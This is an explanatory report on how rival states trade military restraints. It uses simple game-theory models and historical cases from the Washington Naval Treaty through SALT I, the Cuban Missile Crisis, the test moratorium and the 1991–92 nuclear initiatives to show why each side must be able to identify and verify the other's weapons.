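# Security trades in arms control: how rival states exchange restraints, and why they must be able to identify each other's weapons

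## What a security trade is and why rivals make one

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres if the other did the same. The treaty gave them three years. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

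An exchange of this kind is a security trade, in which each of two rivals accepts a limit on its own forces or conduct in return for something that makes it safer. Each side usually offers some form of restraint, meaning that it does not build, deploy, test or use a weapon although it could. The INF Treaty was an explicit trade because the two sides stated the terms to each other, which rivals can do in secret or in public. In an implicit trade, the sides never agree in words, and the restraint lasts because each sees the other holding back and matches it. For example, when the economist Thomas Schelling wrote *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Washington and Moscow had both stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without signing a document, and he thought that each would probably start again if the other did.

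"Security trade" is a descriptive label. Scholars mostly write about arms control, arms control bargains or reciprocal restraint, and they have never fully agreed on what those terms cover. Robert Bowie's early definition, which Michael Krepon included in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), is about agreements between powers. Schelling also counted anything military that two rivals abstain from because each expects the other to do the same. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in *World Politics*, distinguishes negotiation from "tacit bargaining", which is close to what this report calls an implicit trade.

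### Why enemies bargain over weapons

Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in late-1950s America, anyone who claimed a common interest with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the two governments could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Morton Halperin went further in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), arguing that rivals have reasons to cooperate even in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, they name three shared interests: avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

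Even a state that does not want war may start one if weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. If its government thinks war is likely, it compares attacking with being attacked, rather than with staying at peace. Its preparations alarm its rival, which gets ready to strike, and this confirms the government's original fear. Schelling argued that under these conditions a state may benefit from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if its rival loses the same capacity.

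Rivals also have an interest in saving money, because two arms programmes that cancel each other out cost both sides money without making either safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, estimate that states spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their militaries in 2016. According to Arms Control Wonk (2018), the strategist Herman Kahn agreed that saving money mattered but ranked it below preventing war and making war less destructive.

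Schelling said that rivals don't need trust to make a security trade, and thought that pretending to trust each other would get in the way. He pointed out that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass even though they hated each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the more usual view that arms control needs some trust, and that trust is scarcest when states most need an agreement. The two views are closer than they seem. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state doesn't need trust if it can detect cheating at once and respond to it. Trust has to make up for poor detection or a slow response.

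A better objection is that the case for security trades depends on a particular theory of how wars start. Reassurance helps if wars come from mutual fear, but it may do harm if they come from an aggressive state that sees weakness. Jervis cites British conciliation of Germany in the 1930s as the standard warning. He concludes that some cooperation is possible even with a highly aggressive rival, but over a narrower range, because a measure that is good for stability may then be bad military policy. Governments also bargain for advantage. Coe and Vaynman cite Maurer (2018), who emphasises that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

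### The security dilemma, with numbers

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation, which is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

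Governments are bad at seeing how their own actions look to a rival. In 1949 a senator suggested to Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, and Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and he recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

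The simple game below includes the missing option. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or arm. The numbers are invented for illustration. A's result is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to an arms race (1 each), but each does better by arming, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the two states play it only once, they cannot reach mutual restraint.

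Now suppose that arming alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the advantage would bring the state nothing it wants. The game becomes what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt. Holding back is now A's best choice if B holds back too, so A's only remaining reason to arm is fear that B will arm. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 3p to A, and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. A should therefore hold back only if p is more than one half.

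That threshold depends heavily on A's payoff when it holds back and B does not. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will cooperate. Jervis thought the harm from being cheated drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb used this reasoning. They argued that the country's margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Their opponents thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

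Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma too. Go back to the numbers in the table and let the states play round after round, each holding back until it discovers that the other has armed, and then arming for good. Cheating for one round gains a state 1 (4 instead of 3). If the rival finds out, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Let d, between 0 and 1, be how much a state cares about the next round compared with the present one. All those later losses then add up to 2d/(1 − d). If q is the chance that the rival discovers the cheating, holding back is the better choice when

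q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1.

Patience and detection can partly substitute for each other. A patient government, with d at 0.9, gains 1 by cheating but loses 18 in the future if caught, so a 6 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. With d at 0.5, the future loss is only 2, and the chance of discovery has to reach 50 per cent. If d is below one third, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

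This makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to arm, arming is still its best response, however many times they face the choice. Jervis suggested that inspection can help by calming immediate fears and giving warning of danger. He also suggested splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much from a single betrayal and both can check the last step before taking the next.

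### What each side has to know

The game assumes knowledge that real governments have to gather. Each government must know what counts as the limited weapon, how much that weapon is worth to both sides, and whether the other side still has it.

What counts under a security trade depends partly on how the agreement is worded. The INF definitions reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* classify an intermediate-range missile as "deployed" if it is inside a deployment area and "non-deployed" if it is outside one. Rivals also need identification, which means telling from what an outsider can observe whether an object or activity is one that the trade limits. This is harder for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, because the same object may be allowed in one place and forbidden in another. CNAS gives the example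 of riot-control gas, which police may use on a crowd but which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans soldiers from using against enemy troops. Finding a canister of the gas therefore reveals little about whether its intended use is permitted.

The worth of a weapon is harder to establish, and the count is a poor guide to it, judging by the lopsided totals of 1987. Schelling warned that deciding whether a given limit is good or bad for a state takes real strategic analysis, and that the analysis quickly goes out of date. A satellite that both sides welcomed because it gave warning of attack might turn out a year later to be excellent for choosing targets. He also argued that the more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more likely it is to favour one side, so a package of several measures may be easier to agree on than any one of them, because the biases partly cancel.

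Verification means judging from evidence whether a rival is keeping to the terms, including whether it still has a weapon it agreed to give up. The evidence can come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors for watching a rival without its help. It can also come from on-site inspection, in which one side's inspectors visit places where the other has limited weapons or might have them. The INF Treaty relied on both and, according to Atomic Archive, included five types of on-site inspection. An implicit trade normally has to manage without inspectors. Schelling admitted that during the testing pause the Americans had no right to inspect and so could not be sure that the Soviet Union was keeping to it. He thought it probably was, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise.

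States also have to interpret the evidence they have. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races. A problem of control arose during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, against Moscow's wishes, as Jervis notes. President Kennedy then decided that the situation had become too dangerous to continue.

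Both sides need this knowledge. Suppose A keeps its side of a trade but B cannot see that. In the Stag Hunt above, B may put the chance of A's restraint below one half, and then B arms. A can foresee this, so A arms too, even though it was willing to comply and could see what B was doing. Each side therefore has to believe that the other can see its compliance. A state that means to keep a bargain has a selfish reason to let its rival look, up to the point where looking reveals too much else, a limit that the formal model in Coe and Vaynman makes precise. In an implicit trade, the rival must also understand why the state is holding back. The physicist Bernard Feld, in *Inspection Techniques of Arms Control* (1960), thought that unilateral steps could work only if their motives were obvious.

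Good detection can still fail if the response comes too late. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. If the reward for arming alone for one round of the repeated game rises from 4 to 20, as it might if a short head start were nearly decisive, the gain from cheating becomes 17. The patient government's future loss is still 18, so the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 6 per cent to about 94 per cent.

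Schelling and Feld disagreed about whether deep cuts make this problem worse. Schelling thought they might, because a few hidden weapons matter more when both sides have few, and a renewed arms race could be more violent if it started from a low level. Feld argued that a substantially disarmed state needs time to rebuild a dangerous stockpile, and that others can use that time to negotiate or intervene. That delay protects against a state that has to rebuild, but not against one that kept the kind of hidden weapons Schelling worried about.

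## Signed bargains and how their terms are set

Rival states rarely have matching forces. One may have more missiles and the other more bombers, or one may have bases near the likely battlefield while the other has to cross an ocean. Negotiators still have to specify what each side gives up and how much, even if the governments disagree about its value.

The simplest bargain is a like-for-like trade, in which both sides accept the same ceiling on the same kind of weapon. Equal ceilings are easy to defend in a parliament, and negotiators don't have to decide how many bombers equal one submarine. They are harder to agree on when the sides start from different levels, because the side with more weapons has to give up more, as the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

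In an unlike trade, a state gives up one kind of weapon, base or promise in return for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's missile-defence programme is worth 3 to A, but stopping it is worth 5 to B. B's missile programme is worth 4 to B, but stopping it is worth 6 to A. If both programmes stop, A loses 3 and gains 6, while B loses 4 and gains 5. Both are better off, although A gains more. They have to agree on what will stop, but not on what either programme is worth. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the American-Soviet agreements of 1972 both combined like and unlike trades.

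### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington, along with France and Italy, that stopped most of this work. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives the capital ship ceilings for Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted ceilings of 175,000 tons each.

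| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Ceiling on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Capital ships planned for 1942 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. A ceiling of 525,000 tons allows exactly 15 ships of that maximum size, and one of 315,000 tons allows nine, as listed in the last row. The powers planned to take twenty years to reach these numbers because they could keep most of their existing ships until the ships grew old. With a few exceptions, they also agreed not to start building any capital ship for ten years.

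Tonnage and gun calibre limit fighting power, though they do not measure it. A designer who has only 35,000 tons to work with can add armour only by taking weight from the guns or engines. Navies already measured their ships in tons, but not all in the same way, so the negotiators had to define the ton and decide which weights counted. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or spare boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in this condition but calls the definition a useful compromise. Because fuel did not count, navies that had to cross oceans did not have to give up guns and armour to carry more of it. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the powers did not have to argue over each one.

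Japan's acceptance of the lower ratio makes more sense alongside Article XIX, in which Japan, Britain and the United States agreed not to build or enlarge fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam, both American possessions, as well as Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It did not cover Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand or Singapore, which lies west of the line that the negotiators drew at 110 degrees east.

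A fleet gets weaker as it moves away from its repair yards and fuel, so nine Japanese battleships close to home might be able to resist a larger fleet with no strong base nearby. Historians usually treat the freeze on bases as part of what Japan got for accepting fewer ships, though no clause of the treaty links the two. The website Weapons and Warfare argues that the freeze made Japan the dominant military power in the region, which would make the exchange a good one for Japan.

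### How the navies checked each other

Under the treaty, each power promised to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and when it finished the ship, and to give the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. There were no inspectors, but the other powers could compare these reports with what they learned from spies and newspapers.

Governments at the time thought this was enough for counting ships. Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty assessment from 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. French officials thought it was difficult to lay a keel in secret. A battleship took years to build, so a state that discovered a violation had time to respond. In terms of the previous section's repeated game, the chance of discovery was high and the reward for cheating was small.

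Battleships were also easy to identify. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use them as an example of a weapon that an observer can readily tell from its civilian counterpart, the cargo ship. The treaty dealt with the main exception by forbidding the powers to prepare merchant ships for guns in peacetime, though they could strengthen the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

Tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships. The Admiralty admitted that espionage would miss a small excess, but it was not very worried, because a large one would be obvious. Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst offenders against the tonnage limit. But the naval treaties survived years of somewhat overweight ships, which suggests that the Admiralty was right not to worry much about small violations.

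### Cruisers and the end of the naval limits

The negotiators set no limit on how many smaller warships a navy could build, provided each was at most 10,000 tons with guns of at most 8 inches. France wanted to keep it that way, and when it ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios for capital ships and carriers could not apply to other kinds of ship. Navies then built cruisers up to the size and gun limits, and naval writers still call them "treaty cruisers". Coe and Vaynman conclude that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while other forms of arming continued.

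The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to close the gap by limiting British, American and Japanese cruisers as well. It also extended the pause in battleship building. The parties gave up their right to start replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

The Washington Treaty was due to run until the end of 1936, and any one party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan, which no longer accepted a lower ratio, gave notice in December 1934. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936. According to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, it kept the limit of 35,000 tons and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, provided that the other Washington powers accepted the lower gun limit. Japan did not join. The naval limits ended because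 Japan openly rejected the terms and withdrew as the treaty allowed, not because anyone had hidden a battleship.

### Defences and launchers in 1972

Half a century later, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union faced a different problem. They wanted to limit both missiles and missile defences, which affect each other. A state that fears losing part of its missile force to the other side's defences will build more missiles. If it needs 200 warheads to reach their targets and the defences can stop half of those launched, it has to launch 400. The rival then wants better defences against the larger force.

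President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences, and the Interim Agreement, which took effect at the same time, froze offensive launchers for five years.

The ABM Treaty was a like-for-like trade. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each side to defend one area around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. Both sides also gave up defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept the defences around Moscow and the United States kept those around its silos, so the limits were equal although the two sides protected different things.

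Negotiators had to invent a unit for limiting radars, because a large radar can track satellites or warn of an attack as well as guide interceptors. They multiplied a radar's average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres and called the result its "potential". Outside the permitted sites, they banned modern electronically steered radars with a potential above three million, with exceptions for purposes such as tracking objects in space. For example, a radar with an antenna of 100 square metres could emit an average of up to 30,000 watts. They also required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. An outsider can see a radar's location and direction, but not how its owner intends to use it.

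### Why unequal launcher numbers were acceptable

The Interim Agreement covered launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which stood in underground silos, and for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). It set no total for ICBM launchers but barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ones after 1 July 1972. An introduction in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives the numbers as 1,054 launchers for the United States and "an estimated" 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction.

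A protocol does give figures for submarines. The United States could increase its launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet Union used this right in full. The table compares 1972 with the data the two governments agreed on for November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
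|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| ICBM launchers, 1978 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, 1978 | 656 | 950 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, 1978 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Heavy bombers, 1978 | 574 | 156 |

In 1972 the United States thus accepted a limit of 1,710 launchers, against 2,358 for the Soviet Union. It had many more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit, a lead in putting several warheads on one missile, and bases closer to its rival. American critics still thought it had conceded too much. In congressional testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one of them complained that the Soviet Union could keep far more launchers and a far larger total payload. He called the case for the agreements "promissory" because supporters defended them largely as a first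 step towards better ones.

The Soviet government thought it was the one getting too little. In a statement reproduced in San Diego State University's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov pointed out that America's NATO allies also had missile submarines. He said the larger Soviet allowance only partly made up for this and for American submarine bases abroad, and claimed a right to build more submarines if the allies did. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning. Both men repeated their positions on the day of signing, and the two leaders signed anyway, agreeing on the numbers but not on why they were fair.

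Smith also warned that if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty, which had no end date. This made limits on defence part of what the United States gave in exchange for offensive limits that the Soviet Union had yet to accept.

Both agreements relied on national technical means (each side's own satellites and other sensors), with no on-site inspection. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded after a similar American freeze proposal failed in 1964. Silos are large and fixed, so each side could count them from above.

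### What the launcher count missed

Satellites can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and it allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send warheads to several targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, forecast that new missiles with MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on America's Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100, with no change in the number of launchers. A private website attributes the paper to the office of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. By 1978 more than 60 per cent of American launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs held missiles with MIRVs, although the United States had added no launchers.

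The United States also wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing small missiles with much larger ones. The agreement forbade turning launchers for light missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what a heavy missile was. They did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos, which satellites could see, by more than 10–15 per cent. However, a silo that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has about 52 per cent more volume.

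The negotiators left mobile ICBMs for later. The Americans wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify. The Soviets replied that neither country had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. Smith dropped the proposal but declared that the United States would regard deploying them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union.

States bargain over units that both sides can observe, then build up whatever those units do not count. The cruisers of the 1920s are a clear example, since navies built them to the treaty's exact limits. MIRVs are a weaker example because the American programme was under way before the agreement froze launcher numbers. The freeze did not cause the programme, but it left adding warheads to each missile as an obvious way to keep expanding. Later treaties addressed this with counting rules, which assign each missile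 or bomber a number of warheads regardless of how many it carries.

Because the Interim Agreement allowed the two sides unequal numbers of launchers, the American Senate demanded roughly equal limits in future treaties before approving it. When President Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok in 1974, they agreed on identical ceilings, which Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives as 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, and 1,320 systems with MIRVs. Counting bombers made equality easier to accept, because the total now included the weapons in which the United States had the advantage.

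### Would the states have done it anyway?

This may give treaties too much credit, because governments may sign only the limits they already intended to keep. If so, their good compliance shows little about a treaty's value. Nobody can observe what they would have built without a treaty, but their plans and unfinished weapons offer some evidence.

The evidence from the Washington Treaty mostly contradicts the objection. The scrapping tables list 13 American and six Japanese capital ships with an age of zero, meaning they were still under construction. Japan also gave up eight that it had planned but not begun. Britain abandoned four that it was building or planning and agreed to scrap 20 existing ships, two of them only seven years old. The treaty let each power turn two of the ships it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers, but the powers lost most of the money they had already spent on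 the unfinished hulls.

The best counterargument is that Britain might have cancelled its new ships without a treaty because, according to Weapons and Warfare, it could not afford the naval race. But as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared wish to save money does not mean that any of the three states would have stopped alone.

The objection is much stronger for the launcher freeze of 1972. The briefing paper says that the United States had no plans to increase its land-based launchers and no active programme for missile submarines apart from adding MIRVs. Because the paper was written to defend the agreement, it may have understated the American concession, but the unchanged American totals in 1978 support its account.

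Soviet intentions are harder to judge. American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 900 ICBM launchers in 1968, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), so the total had grown by about 700 in four years, counting silos under construction. Growth then stopped. According to the briefing paper, the Soviet Union might have stopped anyway, but it could no longer resume without breaking an agreement. That constraint was a benefit even if Soviet plans did not change, because it gave the United States less reason to arm out of fear.

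Missile defence is an intermediate case. The full American programme was to have 12 sites, according to Russian Life (2007), and work had begun on two to protect missile silos. The treaty allowed only one site of that kind. But the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes congressional support for the programme as "problematic" and lists this among the pressures on the White House to reach a settlement. Congress might therefore well have stopped the other sites without any concession in return.

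The ABM Treaty also outlasted the plans of 1972 by decades. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States left on 13 June 2002 and broke ground a few days later on a missile-defence site in Alaska that the treaty had banned. By the time of the withdrawal, at least, the treaty was stopping the United States from building something its government wanted.

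## Restraint exchanged without a signed agreement

Rivals also limit weapons without signing anything, and sometimes without talking. George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) describes tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence a rival's choices through its own behaviour instead of diplomacy. If this works, the two states have made an implicit trade.

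Suppose A and B each build 100 missiles a year and can estimate each other's output to within about 20. A wants both to slow down, so it cuts its output to 60 and doesn't hide the idle factories. B has to notice the cut, which it could easily have missed if A had gone down only to 90. B also has to interpret the cut as an offer, although a budget crisis in A would look much the same from outside. If B then cuts its output to 60, A has to notice and understand that too. After that, each side monitors the other and keeps its own output down as long as it detects no increase.

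Downs and Rocke were cautious about how often restraint without a signed agreement would succeed, because a state is usually unsure both how much its rival is building and what its rival wants. A small cut is safe, but the rival may not notice it, and a cut large enough to be easily seen puts the state at a greater disadvantage if the rival doesn't follow.

The two sides also have to stop at the same place without discussing where. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange a time or place. Most of his small Connecticut sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Those answers were no better than many others, but they were conspicuous, so each person could expect the other to think of them.

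Schelling thought that enemies find limits in war in a similar way. Two armies can settle on using no poison gas without communicating. A limit that allowed some gas would require them to work out how much, where and against whom. A complete ban is also easier to check than most other limits, since one confirmed use shows that it has been broken.

### The missiles in Turkey

Rivals can make an explicit trade without signing anything. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States had 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, but that this could not be part of any public deal. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would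 withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Publicly, he received only an American promise not to invade the island.

Khrushchev sent a letter that put the Turkish part of the bargain in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. The Americans took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey in April 1963, roughly on schedule. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the passages showing how explicit the deal was.

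The trade would probably have failed if the two sides had tried to match each other's restraint without talking. Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba within days, while the Jupiters would stay in place for months, so he needed to be told in advance that they would be removed. American officials also thought the Jupiters were obsolete, so without the conversation Moscow could have mistaken their removal for routine modernisation.

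Secrecy protected President Kennedy from critics at home and in NATO, but it hurt Khrushchev, who could not show his colleagues or allies what he had won. For decades, most people believed he had simply backed down.

Silent matching and secret deals are less common than public announcements. A government declares its own restraint and says what would end it, but never negotiates with its rival what counts as keeping to it.

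### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Americans went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made a similar promise.

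The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three countries carried out a recognised nuclear test for almost three years.

The pause in nuclear testing lasted longer than the promises to maintain it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

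The governments had also not agreed on what counted as a test. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes about 35 American experiments during the moratorium in which small amounts of nuclear material began to react. The nuclear energy released was less than that of a pound of high explosive. American officials did not count these as weapons tests, but they had not asked the Soviet Union whether it agreed.

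On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had achieved breakout by preparing its tests while it was still refraining from testing, but the American arsenal was large enough that the head start did not give it a decisive advantage.

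### How long restraint survives mistakes

Eisenhower did not resume nuclear testing when the Soviet Union tested in November 1958. A government may also wrongly conclude that its rival has tested, for example by mistaking a small earthquake for an underground explosion.

Suppose that in each round each side has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the other's compliance for cheating, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that neither side makes a mistake in a given round is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Over ten rounds it is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent. If each side arms permanently the first time it thinks the other has cheated, as in the repeated game in the first section, the trade has about a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within ten rounds even if neither side cheats.

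Now let each side overlook the first apparent lapse and react only to the second. Each side then gets through ten rounds if it makes either no mistake or exactly one, which has a probability of

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.914.

The chance that both sides do so is 0.914 squared, or about 84 per cent. The benefit is large at other error rates too.

| Chance of a mistake, per side and round | Trade survives ten rounds, no forgiveness | Trade survives ten rounds, one lapse forgiven |
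|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 84% |
| 10% | 12% | 54% |

The same patience also helps a state that really is cheating. Suppose B cheats in every round and A has a 50 per cent chance of discovering it each time. On average, A makes its first discovery after two rounds and its second after four. With the earlier payoffs, A gets 0 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, so waiting for the second discovery doubles its expected loss from 6 to 12. If B knows that A will overlook one lapse, it can also cheat once without retaliation.

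A can reduce this problem by making its response smaller and less predictable. Suppose that when A sees a lapse, it sometimes lets it pass and otherwise arms for one round before going back to restraint. B gains 1 by cheating, and loses 3 if A then arms for a round while B holds back. Let q be the chance that A discovers the cheating and g the share of discovered lapses that it lets pass. If B cares about both rounds equally, cheating does not pay as long as

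3q(1 − g) ≥ 1.

If A detects every lapse, it can forgive two thirds of them and still deter B. If it detects only half (q = 1/2), it can forgive one third of those it discovers, and if q is below one third, even punishing every discovered lapse won't deter B. States with poor intelligence therefore have the least room to forgive, although they make the most mistakes. Forgiveness is also risky when a short head start is worth a great deal. In the earlier breakout example, B gains 17 from one round of arming alone, so losing 3 afterwards would not deter it.

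### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest exchange of restraint without a signed agreement concerned short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and the warheads of battlefield missiles. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

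Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take short-range weapons off ships. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed these promises and added to them. He said Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based short-range warheads, half of those for air-defence missiles and half of those for short-range aircraft.

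Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons, and the United States finished destroying its ground-launched ones in 2003. Neither side sent inspectors to check any of this. Some of the promises were clear enough to test, because a single nuclear artillery shell in service would have broken a promise to have none. But Russia never published how many warheads it had started with, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had destroyed half of them.

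In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not fully carried out its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The two governments had no procedure for settling the dispute. Sokov (2019), in *Avoiding a Post-INF Missile Race*, describes the status of the initiatives as unclear.

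Outsiders still don't know how many of these weapons Russia has. According to Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, a Russian version of an annual estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, American intelligence agencies put the number between 1,000 and 2,000. The analysts themselves estimate about 1,794, but they had just raised this figure because an American military command had published one of up to 2,000.

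Uncertainty about the weapons' location is also dangerous. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) gives the example of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania that may or may not hold nuclear warheads. In a war, NATO might attack an empty storage site in Kaliningrad to stop Russia from using warheads that were never there.

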